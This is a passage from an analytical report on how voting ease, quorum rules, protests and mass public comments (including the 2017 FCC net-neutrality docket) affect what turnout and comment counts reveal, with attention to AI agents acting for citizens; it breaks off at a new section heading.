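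The policy effects are less certain still. Cantons' welfare spending was 4 to 7 percent lower after the change, but only one of three estimates was statistically significant. Business taxes were 3 to 7 percent lower, also with wide margins of error. Hodler and colleagues had expected changes like these because, in their model, less informed voters are easier to sway with advertising, which gives politicians more reason to please the interest groups that pay for it. The data are consistent with that explanation but can't confirm it, because they don't include campaign spending.

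Patricia Funk's *Social Incentives and Voter Turnout* (2010), which studied the same reform, found a small effect on overall turnout and a more negative one in small communities, where being seen to vote probably matters more. The two studies report different average effects. If some people start voting because it is easier while others stop because nobody sees them do it, the voters may have changed even when turnout is stable.

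Even a very small saving can matter. Some municipalities in the canton of Bern began paying the 0.85 Swiss franc postage on voters' return envelopes. *The Elasticity of Voter Turnout* links this change to a rise in turnout of 1.8 percentage points and a fall in relative support for social democrats and environmentalists.

Other changes have affected the penalty for not voting. In Peru, where the law fines people who don't vote, León ran an experiment that changed people's beliefs about the size of the fine. Hodler and colleagues report that those who believed it was lower were less likely to vote, and that the effect was strongest among people who knew little about politics. An experiment on individual voters can't show what lower fines would do to policy. In Switzerland, Funk found in a working paper that turnout fell when cantons abolished the legal duty to vote, which they had hardly enforced.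 The size of the fall varied widely.

The swing voter's curse gives uninformed people a reason to abstain however easy voting is. But if the Swiss estimates are right, some less informed people had abstained because voting took effort, and voted once it became easier. This is a reason to doubt that people will keep deferring when an agent offers to vote for them.

Making voting easier may have reduced welfare spending in Switzerland, but it had a different effect in Brazil. Electronic voting machines there reduced the number of invalid votes, especially in places where many people couldn't read. According to research by Fujiwara that Hodler and colleagues describe, health care spending rose as more of a state's population used the machines. The countries differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the different results is that the Brazilian machines counted the votes of people who were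 already going to the polls and trying to vote. Their missing votes had not been a sign of deference.

### Telling deference from obstacles

To learn what an organisation would lose if agents voted for everyone, an auditor needs to find out why people abstain now. A survey can distinguish the four common reasons fairly well with three questions.

| Reason for not voting | Did you care about the result? | Did you know enough to choose? | Could you have voted? | What the abstention reveals |
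|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Yes | No | Yes | The person preferred to leave it to others |
| Indifference | No | Yes or no | Yes | The person had little at stake |
| Obstacle, such as a long shift or a confusing form | Usually yes | Yes or no | With difficulty | Mostly how hard voting was |
| Exclusion, such as a missing name on the register | Yes or no | Yes or no | No | Nothing about knowledge or stakes |

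Of the four, only deference is strategic abstention. People who boycott a vote to keep turnout below a quorum also abstain strategically, but they may be well informed and care a lot. Obstacles are a mixed case, because an obstacle that is equally hard for everyone stops people who care little before it stops people who care a lot.

People may not admit that they didn't care or didn't know enough, so it helps to test their knowledge as well. Within three weeks of each Swiss federal vote, researchers telephoned about 1,000 eligible people and asked them to name the issues on the ballot and describe what each proposal would do. A similar survey would suit a large association or a city. If non-voters know as much as voters, obstacles are a more likely explanation than deference. If they know less, they may have been deferring, but they may also not have cared enough to look into the question,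 so the auditor still has to ask whether they cared.

Voting records can rule out some reasons for abstaining without a survey. Someone who votes on one item and skips the next, as many people did in Illinois, was neither excluded nor unable to reach the ballot. The same is true of a shareholder who votes on the directors but not on executive pay. The records still don't show whether a person skipped an item out of deference or indifference. Some people also skip items because the ballot is long or badly laid out, so the auditor should check whether the same question gets more votes when it appears higher on the ballot.

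An organisation can also remove an obstacle for a randomly chosen group of members and see who starts to vote. If it does this by giving them an agent, the agent should handle registration, reminders and submission, but let each member decide whether to vote. The agent should also record whether a member chose to abstain or never replied, because a missing vote could mean either.

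## Predicting how a quorum changes who votes

If a vote has a quorum, people can also abstain as part of a boycott. Organisations adopt quorums to make results more legitimate and representative, or to ensure broad agreement on major changes. *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums* (Maniquet and Morelli, 2013) adds that people who propose a reform have had time to work out what they would gain from it, while some who seem indifferent might oppose it if they knew more or if voting took less effort.

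Most of these arguments treat turnout as a measure of how much the public cares, but it can't be a good measure if the quorum itself changes who votes. After the UK voted to leave the EU in 2016, more than 2.5 million people signed a petition that called for a second referendum and a 75 percent participation quorum. Under such a quorum, Remain supporters could have blocked leaving by staying at home, unless three quarters of the electorate voted without them.

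### Winning by staying at home

Suppose 100 people are eligible to vote on a change, with a participation quorum of 50. Of these, 35 are in favour, 20 are against, and 45 don't care and never vote. If everyone with an opinion votes, turnout is 55 and the change passes by 35 to 20. If six opponents don't vote, turnout is 49 and the change fails. Opponents can block the change this way because the 45 people who don't care also keep turnout down.

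A complete boycott works whenever the supporters can't reach the quorum by themselves, and opponents need one only if they would lose the vote. The temptation therefore arises when

*opponents < supporters < quorum*

If all opponents boycott the vote, supporters need 50 votes of their own to win. A participation quorum of 50 then has the same effect as an approval quorum of 50, so it is much stricter than it appears.

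A boycott can also backfire. Suppose the quorum is 30, with 35 people in favour and 40 against. If everyone votes, the change fails. But if the opponents expect low turnout and don't vote, the 35 supporters meet the quorum alone and the change passes. A single opponent can't prevent this by breaking the boycott, because one no vote can't outweigh 35 yes votes. If only 29 supporters vote, her no vote would even complete the quorum and let the change pass.

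Maniquet and Morelli find this second mistake extremely plausible when supporters only slightly outnumber the quorum. It can't happen if the quorum is half the electorate or more, because supporters who can meet that quorum by themselves can't be in the minority.

### When campaigns bring out the voters

Six people can agree among themselves to boycott a vote, but a boycott by millions usually takes a campaign. *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010) models a referendum as a contest between two campaigns, one for a change and one against it. Each decides how much to spend on getting its supporters to vote, without knowing how the public is divided.

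In the main example, winning is worth 4 units to each campaign, and every division of opinion is equally likely. Each additional unit of spending brings out fewer supporters. A campaign can bring half of its supporters to the polls by spending 0.69 units, but needs to spend a total of 1.19 units to bring 70 percent.

| Participation quorum | Spending against the change | Spending for the change | Expected turnout | Chance the change passes |
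|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or below 16% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0 | 0.96 | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 0 | 1.19 | 35% | 43% |
| Above 49% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With a quorum of 40 percent, the campaign against the change spends nothing and hopes for low turnout. The other campaign spends more than it would without a quorum, but it can't make up for the opponents who don't vote. Expected turnout is 35 percent, which is below the quorum, although it would have been 50 percent with no quorum. Herrera and Mattozzi call this the **quorum paradox**.

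A quorum of 25 percent also reduces turnout, but it makes the change more likely to pass. The campaign in favour brings out about 62 percent of its supporters, so it reaches the quorum whenever at least 40 percent of the public is on its side. Opponents boycott the vote despite the worse odds because a boycott takes no effort. A quorum therefore doesn't always protect the existing law, even when opponents of the change behave sensibly.

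A quorum meant to get 40 percent of people to vote should be set far below 40 percent, at about 12 percent in this example. The campaign against the change then has a reason to boycott only when so little is at stake that turnout would have been under 40 percent anyway. Under Herrera and Mattozzi's assumptions, the quorum should always be less than half of the target turnout.

In 1997, Oregon introduced a 50 percent participation quorum for local votes on property taxes. Stephanie Foley studied 1,117 of these measures for the League of Oregon Cities and found that 141 failed because of the quorum. In 80 percent of those failures, turnout was above 40 percent. Half of the 141 would have passed if enough extra people had turned out to meet the quorum, even if all of them had voted no.

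For example, a measure with 27 percent of the electorate in favour and 17 percent against fails because turnout is only 44 percent. If another 6 percent vote no, it passes by 27 to 23. Voting no could have been a mistake in about 70 of the 1,117 Oregon votes, or roughly 6 percent. The figures don't show that anybody boycotted, since people may have stayed at home for ordinary reasons.

### When people decide for themselves

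In smaller groups, people may work out for themselves whether to vote. Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko (2023), in *Approval vs. Participation Quorums*, compare the two quorums in a model where each person prefers one side, voting takes everyone the same effort, and people vote only if their vote is likely enough to change the result. Apart from nobody voting, they find two kinds of stable outcome. In an "abstention" equilibrium, all opponents of a change stay at home and at least some supporters vote. In a "coordination" equilibrium, people on both sides vote.

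Both can happen in the same group, depending on what people expect of each other. An opponent who expects her side to boycott should stay home, but she may have good reason to vote if she expects the rest of her side to vote.

For a given threshold, participation and approval quorums produce the same abstention equilibria, because turnout equals the number of yes votes when no opponent votes. The coordination equilibria can differ, but only when voting takes little effort and one side is clearly but not overwhelmingly larger. Even then, turnout and results differ only slightly.

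Vorobyev and colleagues find that coordination is possible in fewer situations under an approval quorum, but Maniquet and Morelli argue that an approval quorum removes every reason to boycott. Both can be right because voting takes no effort in Maniquet and Morelli's main model. Under an approval quorum, a no vote can never help a change to pass, so an opponent might as well vote if it takes no effort. If voting takes effort, she may abstain because her vote will probably make no difference. A no vote matters only if the yes votes reach the quorum, and if the quorum is more than half of the electorate, a no vote can never matter.

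Under a participation quorum, an opponent may stay home even if voting is free, because her vote could help meet the quorum and pass the proposal she opposes. Under an approval quorum, she abstains only to save herself the trouble of voting. Maniquet and Morelli acknowledge that this difference disappears when campaigns determine turnout, as in Herrera and Mattozzi's model, because a campaign that expects the yes votes to fall short can save its money under either rule.

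An organisation that switches to an approval quorum also needs to choose a new threshold. In the group of 100, an approval quorum of 50 would block the change even if everyone with an opinion voted, because only 35 people support it. With an approval quorum of 30, the change would pass, and opponents could not prevent that by not voting.

Vorobyev and colleagues nevertheless conclude that if a designer doesn't know how opinion will divide, the most reasonable choices are often an approval quorum close to half of the electorate or no quorum at all. They judge a quorum by the total benefit to voters minus the effort of voting. A quorum of half can work well in their model because nobody is indifferent, so even if every opponent stays home, the number of yes votes shows whether supporters are a majority. Where many people don't care, as in the group of 100, the same quorum would block changes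 that most people with an opinion want.

### Evidence from referendums and laboratories

Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout*, examined all the referendums held between 1970 and 2007 in countries that were EU members at the time of writing. They estimated that a participation quorum increases abstention by more than ten percentage points, and found no such effect for approval quorums. However, countries choose their own rules, and those with participation quorums may differ in other ways that affect turnout.

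Experiments avoid this problem by giving similar people different rules. Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2016), in *Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts*, had groups of nine vote on a change with no quorum, a participation quorum of four or an approval quorum of three. The two quorums are almost equally strict, since they treat only two of the 55 possible combinations of yes and no votes differently. Both quorums reduced turnout and made opponents of the change much more likely to boycott the vote, but the participation quorum had the larger effect.

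In a later experiment with the same thresholds, Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues added a small reward for voting, to represent a sense of duty. The 216 participants, all students in Heidelberg, voted in groups of nine over 48 rounds. In each round, they learned which side they were on and how likely the others were to favour the change. Then they named the highest price they would pay to vote, from 0 to 100 points, and voted if a randomly drawn price was no higher than that. Being on the winning side earned 425 points, and voting earned 25 points whatever the result.

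When participants could expect five of the nine to favour the change, 46 percent of its opponents voted without a quorum, 25 percent with a participation quorum and 43 percent with an approval quorum. The drop from 46 to 43 percent was not statistically significant. Supporters voted at almost the same rate under all three rules. The approval quorum clearly reduced opponents' turnout only when they expected to be in a large majority. Their turnout then fell from 66 to 58 percent, probably because they thought the supporters would fall short even if opponents didn't vote.

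The experiment also included the harsher kind of rejection quorum, under which four no votes are enough to block a change. This rule led more opponents to vote when they expected to be outnumbered. The table shows the chance that a change would pass under each of the four rules, calculated from how often people on each side voted.

| Rule | 3 of 9 in favour | 4 of 9 in favour | 5 of 9 in favour | 6 of 9 in favour |
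|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quorum | 11% | 34% | 66% | 89% |
| Participation quorum of four | 16% | 39% | 62% | 78% |
| Approval quorum of three | 7% | 30% | 62% | 85% |
| Harsher rejection quorum of four | 4% | 19% | 48% | 80% |

The participation quorum made the smaller side more likely to win in every column. Changes that few people wanted passed more often because the quorum led so many opponents to stay home, while changes that most people wanted failed more often because turnout fell short of the quorum. The approval quorum made every change slightly harder to pass, which is closer to what a designer would expect of a quorum.

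The two experiments gave different results on whether approval quorums cause boycotts. In the later one, only the participation quorum made people significantly more likely to refuse to vote at any price. The reward for voting probably explains the difference, because an opponent who gets some satisfaction from voting has less reason to abstain. If so, an approval quorum should work better where people feel a duty to vote.

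### How high is too high?

In *A Referendum Experiment with Participation Quorums*, Hizen (2015) varied the size of the quorum. Seventy-eight students at Hokkaido University in Japan voted in groups of 13 over 20 rounds in 2007. Voting was free. Each student had a 51 or 60 percent chance, depending on the session, of being on side A rather than side B. The winners received 200 yen each and the losers nothing. If turnout missed the quorum, everyone got 100 yen, so students who expected to lose had a reason to abstain and keep turnout below it.

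With a quorum of five or fewer, most people on both sides voted. With a quorum of seven, when side B was clearly the smaller side, its turnout fell from 70–90 percent to 10–30 percent. Most of these rounds were still valid, because side A could often reach seven without side B. Side A could rarely reach a quorum of nine or more alone, and turnout missed the quorum in 41 of those 48 rounds, compared with only 2 of the other 72.

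The smaller side won outright in only 3 of the 120 rounds, each time because side B happened to have seven members and several of them abstained. The published version, Hizen (2021), reports that the side that expected to be smaller abstained even more in larger groups. This suggests that boycotts don't happen only in small groups, though even the larger groups were tiny compared with a national electorate.

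Hizen recommends either no quorum or one so low that most voters expect turnout to be far above it, so that an opponent has little hope of invalidating the vote by abstaining. Zwart (2007), in *Fixing the quorum*, reaches similar advice from theory. Zwart shows that some quorum makes the result match what the whole population wants, but that even then the proposal may fail every time because people expect it to. A designer who doesn't know the right level will generally do more harm by setting the quorum too high than too low.

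### Boycotts and the secret ballot

If only one side votes, anyone who sees a person at the polling station knows how that person is voting. In the group of 100, a voter has a 64 percent chance of being a supporter if nobody boycotts, and a 100 percent chance if all 20 opponents boycott. Staying at home during the boycott reveals less about a person's view, because 45 of the 65 people who stay at home have no opinion.

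*How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes*, a theoretical paper on the same incentives, warns that quorums can put the secrecy of the vote in doubt. This mainly harms supporters of the change. An employer or landlord who opposes it can identify likely supporters just by noticing who goes to vote. Supporters who fear the consequences may stay at home, which makes the quorum harder to reach.

Real votes have come close to this. In 1926, Germans voted on confiscating the property of their former royal families. According to Herrera and Mattozzi, 93 percent of the votes were in favour, but the proposal failed because it needed yes votes from a majority of all eligible voters. Someone who guessed that each voter was in favour would have been right 93 percent of the time. When Slovenians voted on assisted dying in November 2025, only about 47 percent voted for the law, so the same guess would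 have been wrong more often than right.

An organisation that must keep a participation quorum can limit the harm by not publishing who took part. An association that votes by a show of hands, or takes a register at the door, may have to change how it votes to do this.

### Italy, Taiwan and Slovenia in 2025

Prime Minister Meloni refused to vote in Italy's June 2025 referendums, where turnout was about 30 percent and the quorum was 50 percent. Maniquet and Morelli list earlier rounds of Italian referendums that also missed the quorum, in 1997, 1999, 2000, 2003, 2005 and 2009. They consider the 2005 vote on embryo research and fertility treatment the clearest case of strategic abstention, because the Vatican and Catholic bishops had encouraged people not to vote. Turnout was about 25 percent, and 88 percent of votes were in favour of lifting limits on research.

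The 1999 referendum on the electoral system came much closer to the quorum. Herrera and Mattozzi give its turnout as 49.6 percent, with 91.5 percent of votes in favour. If another half a percent of the electorate had voted against the proposal, it would have passed.

The 2025 referendums would probably have missed the quorum even without a boycott. If the quorum rule reduces turnout in Italy by about ten points, in line with the European estimate, turnout without the rule would have been around 40 percent. The effect could be larger in Italy, though, because politicians there have had decades to learn how boycotts work.

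Taiwan's vote on a nuclear plant in August 2025 missed its approval quorum, although about 74 percent of the votes were in favour. Opponents couldn't improve their chances by staying at home under this rule, as they could under Taiwan's previous 50 percent participation quorum. Under the previous rule, a proposal on relations with China won 92 percent of the votes but failed because turnout was only 45 percent. The smaller margin in 2025 is what one would expect if the new rule brought more opponents to the polls, but the subjects of the two votes were too different to establish that it did.

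In Slovenia's vote on assisted dying, the law's supporters might have gained from a boycott, because parliament had already passed the law. But under the rejection quorum, staying home couldn't help them, since it wouldn't reduce the number of votes against the law. About 19 percent of the electorate voted for the law. If Slovenia had used a 40 percent participation quorum instead, turnout would have cleared it by only about one point, and fewer than one in ten of those voters could have saved the law by staying home.

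### What a missed quorum shows

When people vote for themselves, a missed participation quorum shows that too few supporters turned out to reach it alone. It doesn't show that most people opposed the change or didn't care about it. In the group of 100, the change fails with 35 people in favour and 20 against, and a newspaper that reported "public indifference" would be wrong about the six people who decided the result.

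An opinion poll can help to estimate how many opponents stayed at home because of the quorum. If both sides would otherwise have been equally likely to vote, then

*missing no votes ≈ yes votes × (opponents ÷ supporters in the poll) − actual no votes*

In the group of 100, the poll would find 20 opponents for every 35 supporters. With 35 yes votes and 14 no votes, the formula gives six missing opponents, which is correct. In a real vote, some of the missing opponents may have abstained for other reasons, such as deferring to people who knew more, so the estimate is best read as an upper limit on the size of a boycott. It is most useful when the poll and the vote differ widely. If a poll finds the public evenly divided but 90 percent of the votes are in favour, there was probably a boycott.

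A missed approval quorum is easier to interpret, because opponents can't cause it by staying at home. In Taiwan, 21.7 percent of the electorate went out and voted for the plant to operate. Others may have wanted it too, but not enough to make the trip. The number of no votes is a much poorer measure of the opposition, since opponents who expected the proposal to fall short had little reason to vote.

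Similarly, if the votes against a law miss a Slovenian-style rejection quorum, too few people objected strongly enough to vote against it. That isn't evidence that the public supports the law. Under any of the three rules, officials reporting the result should give the yes and no votes as shares of the whole electorate as well as of the votes cast. In the Taiwan vote, 74 percent of the votes cast were in favour, but these came from 21.7 percent of the electorate. A reader who sees only one of these figures will probably misjudge the result.

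## Drawing conclusions from counts of comments, petitions and protests

A referendum law specifies in advance what happens if a measure gets a given number of votes. An official who gets 500 letters about a bypass, or sees a crowd of 700 outside the town hall, has no such rule, so she has to decide what the number means and may ignore it. This gives her some protection against AI agents, because she can give less weight to a count that looks inflated. But to adjust it by the right amount, she needs to know roughly who takes part and why.

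### Who joins a protest

A city council that has changed its bus timetable may not know whether the new one works, and each passenger knows only how often her own buses are late. In *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, Lohmann (1993) examines what a political leader in such a situation can learn from the size of a protest. Protesting takes effort, and everyone could leave it to others, but Lohmann shows that self-interested people may still take part when the leader responds to the turnout.

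Some people in the model decide whether to protest regardless of what they know. In the bus example, committed opponents of the timetable protest even if their own buses are punctual, because they want to push the council into a change. Its committed supporters stay at home even if their buses are late. People who rarely take the bus don't care enough to protest. Regular passengers with no fixed view protest only if their buses have been late. Lohmann calls them activist moderates, and only their protest is evidence about the timetable.

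Suppose the council expects 300 committed opponents at any protest, plus about 100 regular passengers if the timetable works and 400 if it doesn't. A crowd of 700 is then evidence that the timetable is failing, but a crowd of 400 is not. The council should subtract the 300 and change the timetable only if the remainder exceeds a threshold such as 250.

Much of what people know doesn't affect the size of the crowd. For example, some opponents have had punctual buses, some supporters have waited half an hour in the rain, and the occasional passengers have had a few late buses between them. If an agent made complaining effortless, the occasional passengers might start to report what they know. The count would then be more informative, as long as they complained only when their buses were late.

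An official can make a similar allowance when one side is more active than the other. Suppose 400 people write against a bypass and 150 write in favour. If she knows from earlier schemes that about 4 percent of opponents write and only 1 percent of supporters, she can estimate that there are 10,000 opponents and 15,000 supporters. But if agents triple the opponents' rate without her knowledge, she will get 1,200 letters from them and wrongly conclude that there are 30,000 opponents.

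### Unpredictable activists

The council could subtract the 300 committed opponents because it knew how many to expect. Ekmekci and Lauermann (2019), in *Information Aggregation in Large Protests*, study what happens when the number of such activists varies unpredictably. They measure how much a protest reveals by

*informativeness = difference in expected turnout ÷ typical variation in the number of activists*

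where the difference is between a policy that is failing and one that is working, and the typical variation is the standard deviation. In the bus example, the difference is 300 people. If the number of activists typically varies by 50, the informativeness is 6 and the council can almost always tell whether the timetable works. If it varies by 300, the informativeness is 1. A council that started with no idea either way would then draw the wrong conclusion about three times in ten. A thousand activists who always come do less harm than a few hundred who may or may not.

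Unpredictable activists can also discourage everyone else. When the council can't tell what a crowd means, it responds less to the crowd's size, so passengers whose buses are late have less reason to join. If they stay away, the crowd becomes even less informative. In Ekmekci and Lauermann's model, a small increase in variation in activist turnout can end informative protest altogether. This is most likely when officials need a lot of evidence to change their minds. When a protest already reveals a lot, the incentive is reversed, and people may stay at home because the others will probably succeed without them.

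When people can protest for either side and taking part is a burden for everyone, usually only one of the two protests survives, because officials pay less attention to the less reliable one and people stop joining it. Ekmekci and Lauermann suggest this is one reason large protests against motorways and airports are common while protests in favour of them are rare. A new road may therefore have supporters even if officials hear from none of them.

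### When effort makes a protest more credible

Ekmekci and Lauermann find that when joining a protest takes almost no effort for nearly everyone, an official can learn either almost as much as possible from the turnout or almost nothing. The outcome depends on how reliable each person's information is and how hard the official is to convince.

For example, the council may want to be 80 percent sure that the timetable is failing before it changes it, while passengers would change it if it was more likely than not to be failing. One more protester matters only when the crowd is at the size where the council is undecided, which means that the council is exactly 80 percent sure. A passenger whose own buses have been punctual should take this into account. If personal experience is a correct guide 70 percent of the time, she should conclude that the timetable is still 63 percent likely to be failing:

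*odds of failure = (80 ÷ 20) × (30 ÷ 70) ≈ 1.7 to 1*

She therefore wants the council to change the timetable, and if protesting is free, she will join the protest even though her own buses are punctual. Everyone else has reason to join too, so the council learns nothing from the crowd. But if personal experience is right 90 percent of the time, the same calculation gives her only a 31 percent chance that the timetable is failing. She then stays at home, only people with late buses protest, and the crowd is as informative as it can be. In this example, she stays at home if personal experience is right more than 80 percent of the time, which is also the certainty the council requires.

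Requiring effort to take part helps in the 70 percent case. A passenger whose buses run late is 90 percent sure that the timetable is failing, so she will put up with more trouble than a passenger with punctual buses, who is 63 percent sure. Some people with punctual buses then stay at home, and the size of the crowd again depends on how the buses are running. If personal experience is reliable enough, however, requiring effort only keeps away people with useful information.

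Ekmekci and Lauermann contrast this with binding votes among people who want the same outcome, where effort generally reduces the information in the votes. Their result also suggests that agents will do less damage to a count of broken street lights, which residents can see for themselves, than to a count of people who think a transport plan will fail.

### A town of 100,000

The timetable example assumed that officials know how people behave. Agents could make that much harder. Consider an official in a town of 100,000 people who must decide whether to approve a quarry. It will seriously harm either 2,000 residents or 10,000, and she has only the number of letters to go by. Before agents, 5 percent of the people it would harm write to her, and 0.02 percent of everyone else. In each case,

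*letters = people harmed × their response rate + everyone else × their response rate*

If the quarry would harm 2,000 people, she can expect 100 letters from them and about 20 from the other 98,000. If it would harm 10,000, she can expect 500 from them and 18 from the rest. The table compares these totals with those she might receive once people have agents.

| Response rates (harmed, everyone else) | Letters if 2,000 harmed | Letters if 10,000 harmed | Difference |
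|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 0.02% | 120 | 518 | 398 |
| 40% and 0.16% | 957 | 4,144 | 3,187 |
| 40% and 30% | 30,200 | 31,000 | 800 |
| 40% and 31% | 31,180 | 31,900 | 720 |

More letters aren't a problem in themselves. In the second row, agents make everyone eight times as likely to write, and the official can distinguish the two cases as easily as before. In the third row, agents make writing so easy that people with little at stake write almost as often as people with a lot at stake. The two totals still differ by 800 letters, about twice the difference before agents.

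Chance alone wouldn't hide that difference. If each person decides independently and the official knows both response rates exactly, the total will typically vary by only about 145 letters. If she used 30,600 letters as the cutoff, she would be wrong about three times in a thousand.

But she doesn't know the rates. If 31 percent of the unharmed residents write instead of 30 percent, she gets 900 to 980 extra letters, which is more than the difference she is looking for. A quarry that harms 2,000 people could produce more letters than she expects from one that harms 10,000. Before agents, her estimate could tolerate much larger errors in the rates. A quarry that harmed 2,000 residents would have produced a total of 518 letters only if those residents wrote at five times the expected rate, or everyone else wrote at more than twenty times theirs.

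Ekmekci and Lauermann note that uncertainty about how burdensome people find it to take part has much the same effect as uncertainty about the number of activists. If the official's estimate of the second rate is typically off by three percentage points, the error amounts to about 2,800 letters. Assuming both cases seemed equally likely at first, she would then pick the right one only about 56 percent of the time, even if she knew the other rate exactly.

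She could measure the response rate with a survey, but to get it within 0.4 percentage points she would have to question about a third of the town. Asking people whether the quarry would harm them would be much easier. In a random sample of 300 residents, about 6 would say yes in one case and about 30 in the other, if they answered accurately.

### Twenty-two million comments

Before generative AI, officials already had to deal with participation that took very little effort. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, proposed to repeal its rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all data the same. It received more than 22 million comments. *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* (Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor, 2017) covers the 21.7 million that people or software submitted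 online. Only 6 percent were unique, and seven texts made up 38 percent of the total. For 57 percent of the comments, the email address was temporary or also appeared on another comment.

On 19 July, 475,482 comments arrived in the same second, almost all in favour of net neutrality. The timing suggests automation but doesn't prove forgery, because a campaign can collect comments from real people and submit them together. Another batch contained 86,237 comments against the rules, no two exactly alike. They all followed the same pattern, with interchangeable phrases. In one comment a policy had "functioned supremely well", and in another it had "functioned fabulously smoothly". Varied wording was therefore weak evidence of separate authors even before language models.

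The New York attorney general's office found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments the FCC received on net neutrality were fake, Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. According to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*, about 8.5 million came from a secret campaign by the largest broadband companies, and a single college student apparently submitted about 7.7 million.

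Analysts who tried to filter out fake comments reached opposite conclusions. Morning Consult's *Bots Lose, Real Americans Win With the Internet Policy Debate* reports that a study for Broadband for America, an industry group, found 69.9 percent in favour of repeal after removing comments deemed fake or sent from unverifiable foreign addresses. But the unique comments in that study overwhelmingly favoured keeping the rules, according to eWeek. *Filtering Out the Bots* (Singel, 2018) used about 800,000 comments that a data scientist had separated from form letters and fraud campaigns, and reported that 99.7 percent opposed repeal. The analysis included a manual review of 1,000 of these comments, and all but three opposed repeal (Education Week, 2018).

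A sample of 1,000 is large enough to show that nearly all of the 800,000 comments opposed repeal, but it can't show what the public thought, because people who write their own comments on telecommunications law are unusual. Removing form letters also removes real people who agreed with a text and sent it, while a filter based on addresses lets through forged comments that use a real American's name and address. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of public opinion, and an auditor who reports one should say which comments the filter removed.

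The agency avoided the problem by not using the count. In its order repealing the rules, the FCC said it had not relied on comments without substance, including "thousands" of identical or nearly identical ones that only expressed support or opposition. "Thousands" greatly understated the number, since seven texts accounted for more than eight million comments. In letters to senators, FCC chairman Ajit Pai argued that if the agency decided by tallying comments, it would need calculators instead of commissioners (FCC, 2018). He also wrote that comments under false names had not affected its decision.

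If so, the number of genuine comments had no effect either. People who sent a form letter because they expected officials to count it wasted their time, although sending it may not have taken long.

### What agencies have to answer

Under US law, what an agency has to answer depends on what a comment contains, not on how many people sent it. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules, requires them to consider comments and answer the significant ones. If one engineer shows that a proposed safety limit rests on a faulty measurement, the agency must address that point, but it has no such point to answer when 50,000 people write only that they dislike the limit. The FCC concluded that it had no legal duty to verify commenters' identities.

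Agency staff organise comments by content. At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), staff or contractors group form letters together and divide longer comments into parts, according to the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*. One person's detailed comment can therefore appear under several issues, while a campaign with 50,000 letters may appear only once.

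People disagree about whether 50,000 copies of a form letter add anything beyond the first. The Regulatory Review's *Mass Comments' Opportunity Costs* (2021) argues that the extra copies usually don't, and that counting comments is a terrible way to combine people's preferences. The Center for Progressive Reform objects to dismissing comments for using language a group suggested. Companies also pay professionals to draft their comments, and a form letter can still express its sender's view.

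Both have a point, and which is right depends on what the agency needs to know. The number of people who think a chemical causes cancer is irrelevant to whether it does. If a rule depends on how much people value a quiet night, the number who care is relevant, but the people who comment are still an unrepresentative group. An intermediate case is when 500 households each report a flooded cellar and give the address and date. Each letter adds evidence because it describes a different event, so an official should count the separate events rather than the letters.

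The content of the letters could also help the official with the quarry. If every letter stated honestly how the quarry would affect its writer, she could estimate how many people it would harm by reading a random 300 of the 30,000. About 8 would describe serious harm if the quarry harmed 2,000 people, and about 39 if it harmed 10,000. She would need a rough idea of what share of harmed residents write, but she wouldn't need to know how likely unharmed residents were to write. The method fails if agents turn mild annoyance into convincing accounts of harm.

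### Did large campaigns change the rules?

*Lost in the Flood* (2019), a working paper by Balla and colleagues, examines more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns that organisations ran on EPA rules between 2012 and 2016. It finds that the agency responded to the vast majority of the campaigns, but the final rules had little in common with what the campaigns asked for. Prasad's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns* gives more detail on the same research. Half of the campaigns had no more than about 408 submissions, although a few enormous ones raised the average to more than 10,000. The average text was 223 words.

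| | Mass comment campaigns | Comments by companies and organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Share the EPA acknowledged | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of references in its response | 3 | 14 |
| Agreement between requested and actual changes | 26% | 42% |

These figures suggest that the EPA noticed campaigns but gave little weight to their size, though they can't establish why. Supporters of regulation mostly campaigned for stricter rules, while regulated companies asked for fewer requirements or later deadlines, so the two groups differed in their aims as well as their numbers. The organisations' comments were also longer and contained more technical evidence. A rule can also match a request that didn't influence it. A better test would compare large and small campaigns that made the same request and argued for it equally well.

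Long, technical comments don't guarantee a change of policy either. *When Will They Listen* examines rules with large economic effects and finds that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, but requests for substantive changes succeeded much less often.

### Protests and legislators

Legislators have more reason than agencies to care about numbers, because they want to be re-elected. Gause (2020), in *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest*, compared roll-call votes in the US Congress from 1991 to early 1997 with protests on civil rights, minority issues and civil liberties that the *New York Times* reported. Legislators were more likely to support protesters' preferences than those of non-protesters. They were also more likely to support protesters from racial and ethnic minorities, low-income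 groups and grassroots organisations than protesters with more resources.

This is what one would expect if legislators treat protest as a costly signal, an action that is informative because people with little at stake would not go to the trouble. A well-funded group can hire buses and organisers for an issue it cares about mildly. When people give up a day's wages to protest, the issue probably matters a lot to them, and a legislator who ignores it may lose their votes.

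The evidence is less direct than the theory. Newspapers don't report every protest, and protests by poorer groups may have to be unusually large or dramatic to get into the *New York Times*. Legislators may also have supported these groups for reasons unrelated to the effort of protesting.

If the explanation is right, agents could help some poorer groups and harm others. A group that rarely managed to organise before might gain. A group that already organised, but with great difficulty, could lose the advantage Gause describes, because its 5,000 messages would look the same as 5,000 from a well-funded campaign. Street protests would keep more of that advantage, since people still have to attend in person even if an agent arranges their transport.

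## Checking whether AI has distorted a comment or petition count

A legislator who gets 5,000 similar messages about one bill may suspect that AI is behind them. She could mean that AI wrote the messages, that software sent them, that the people named as senders never agreed to them, or that far fewer people would have written without AI. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

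### 84 suspected cases

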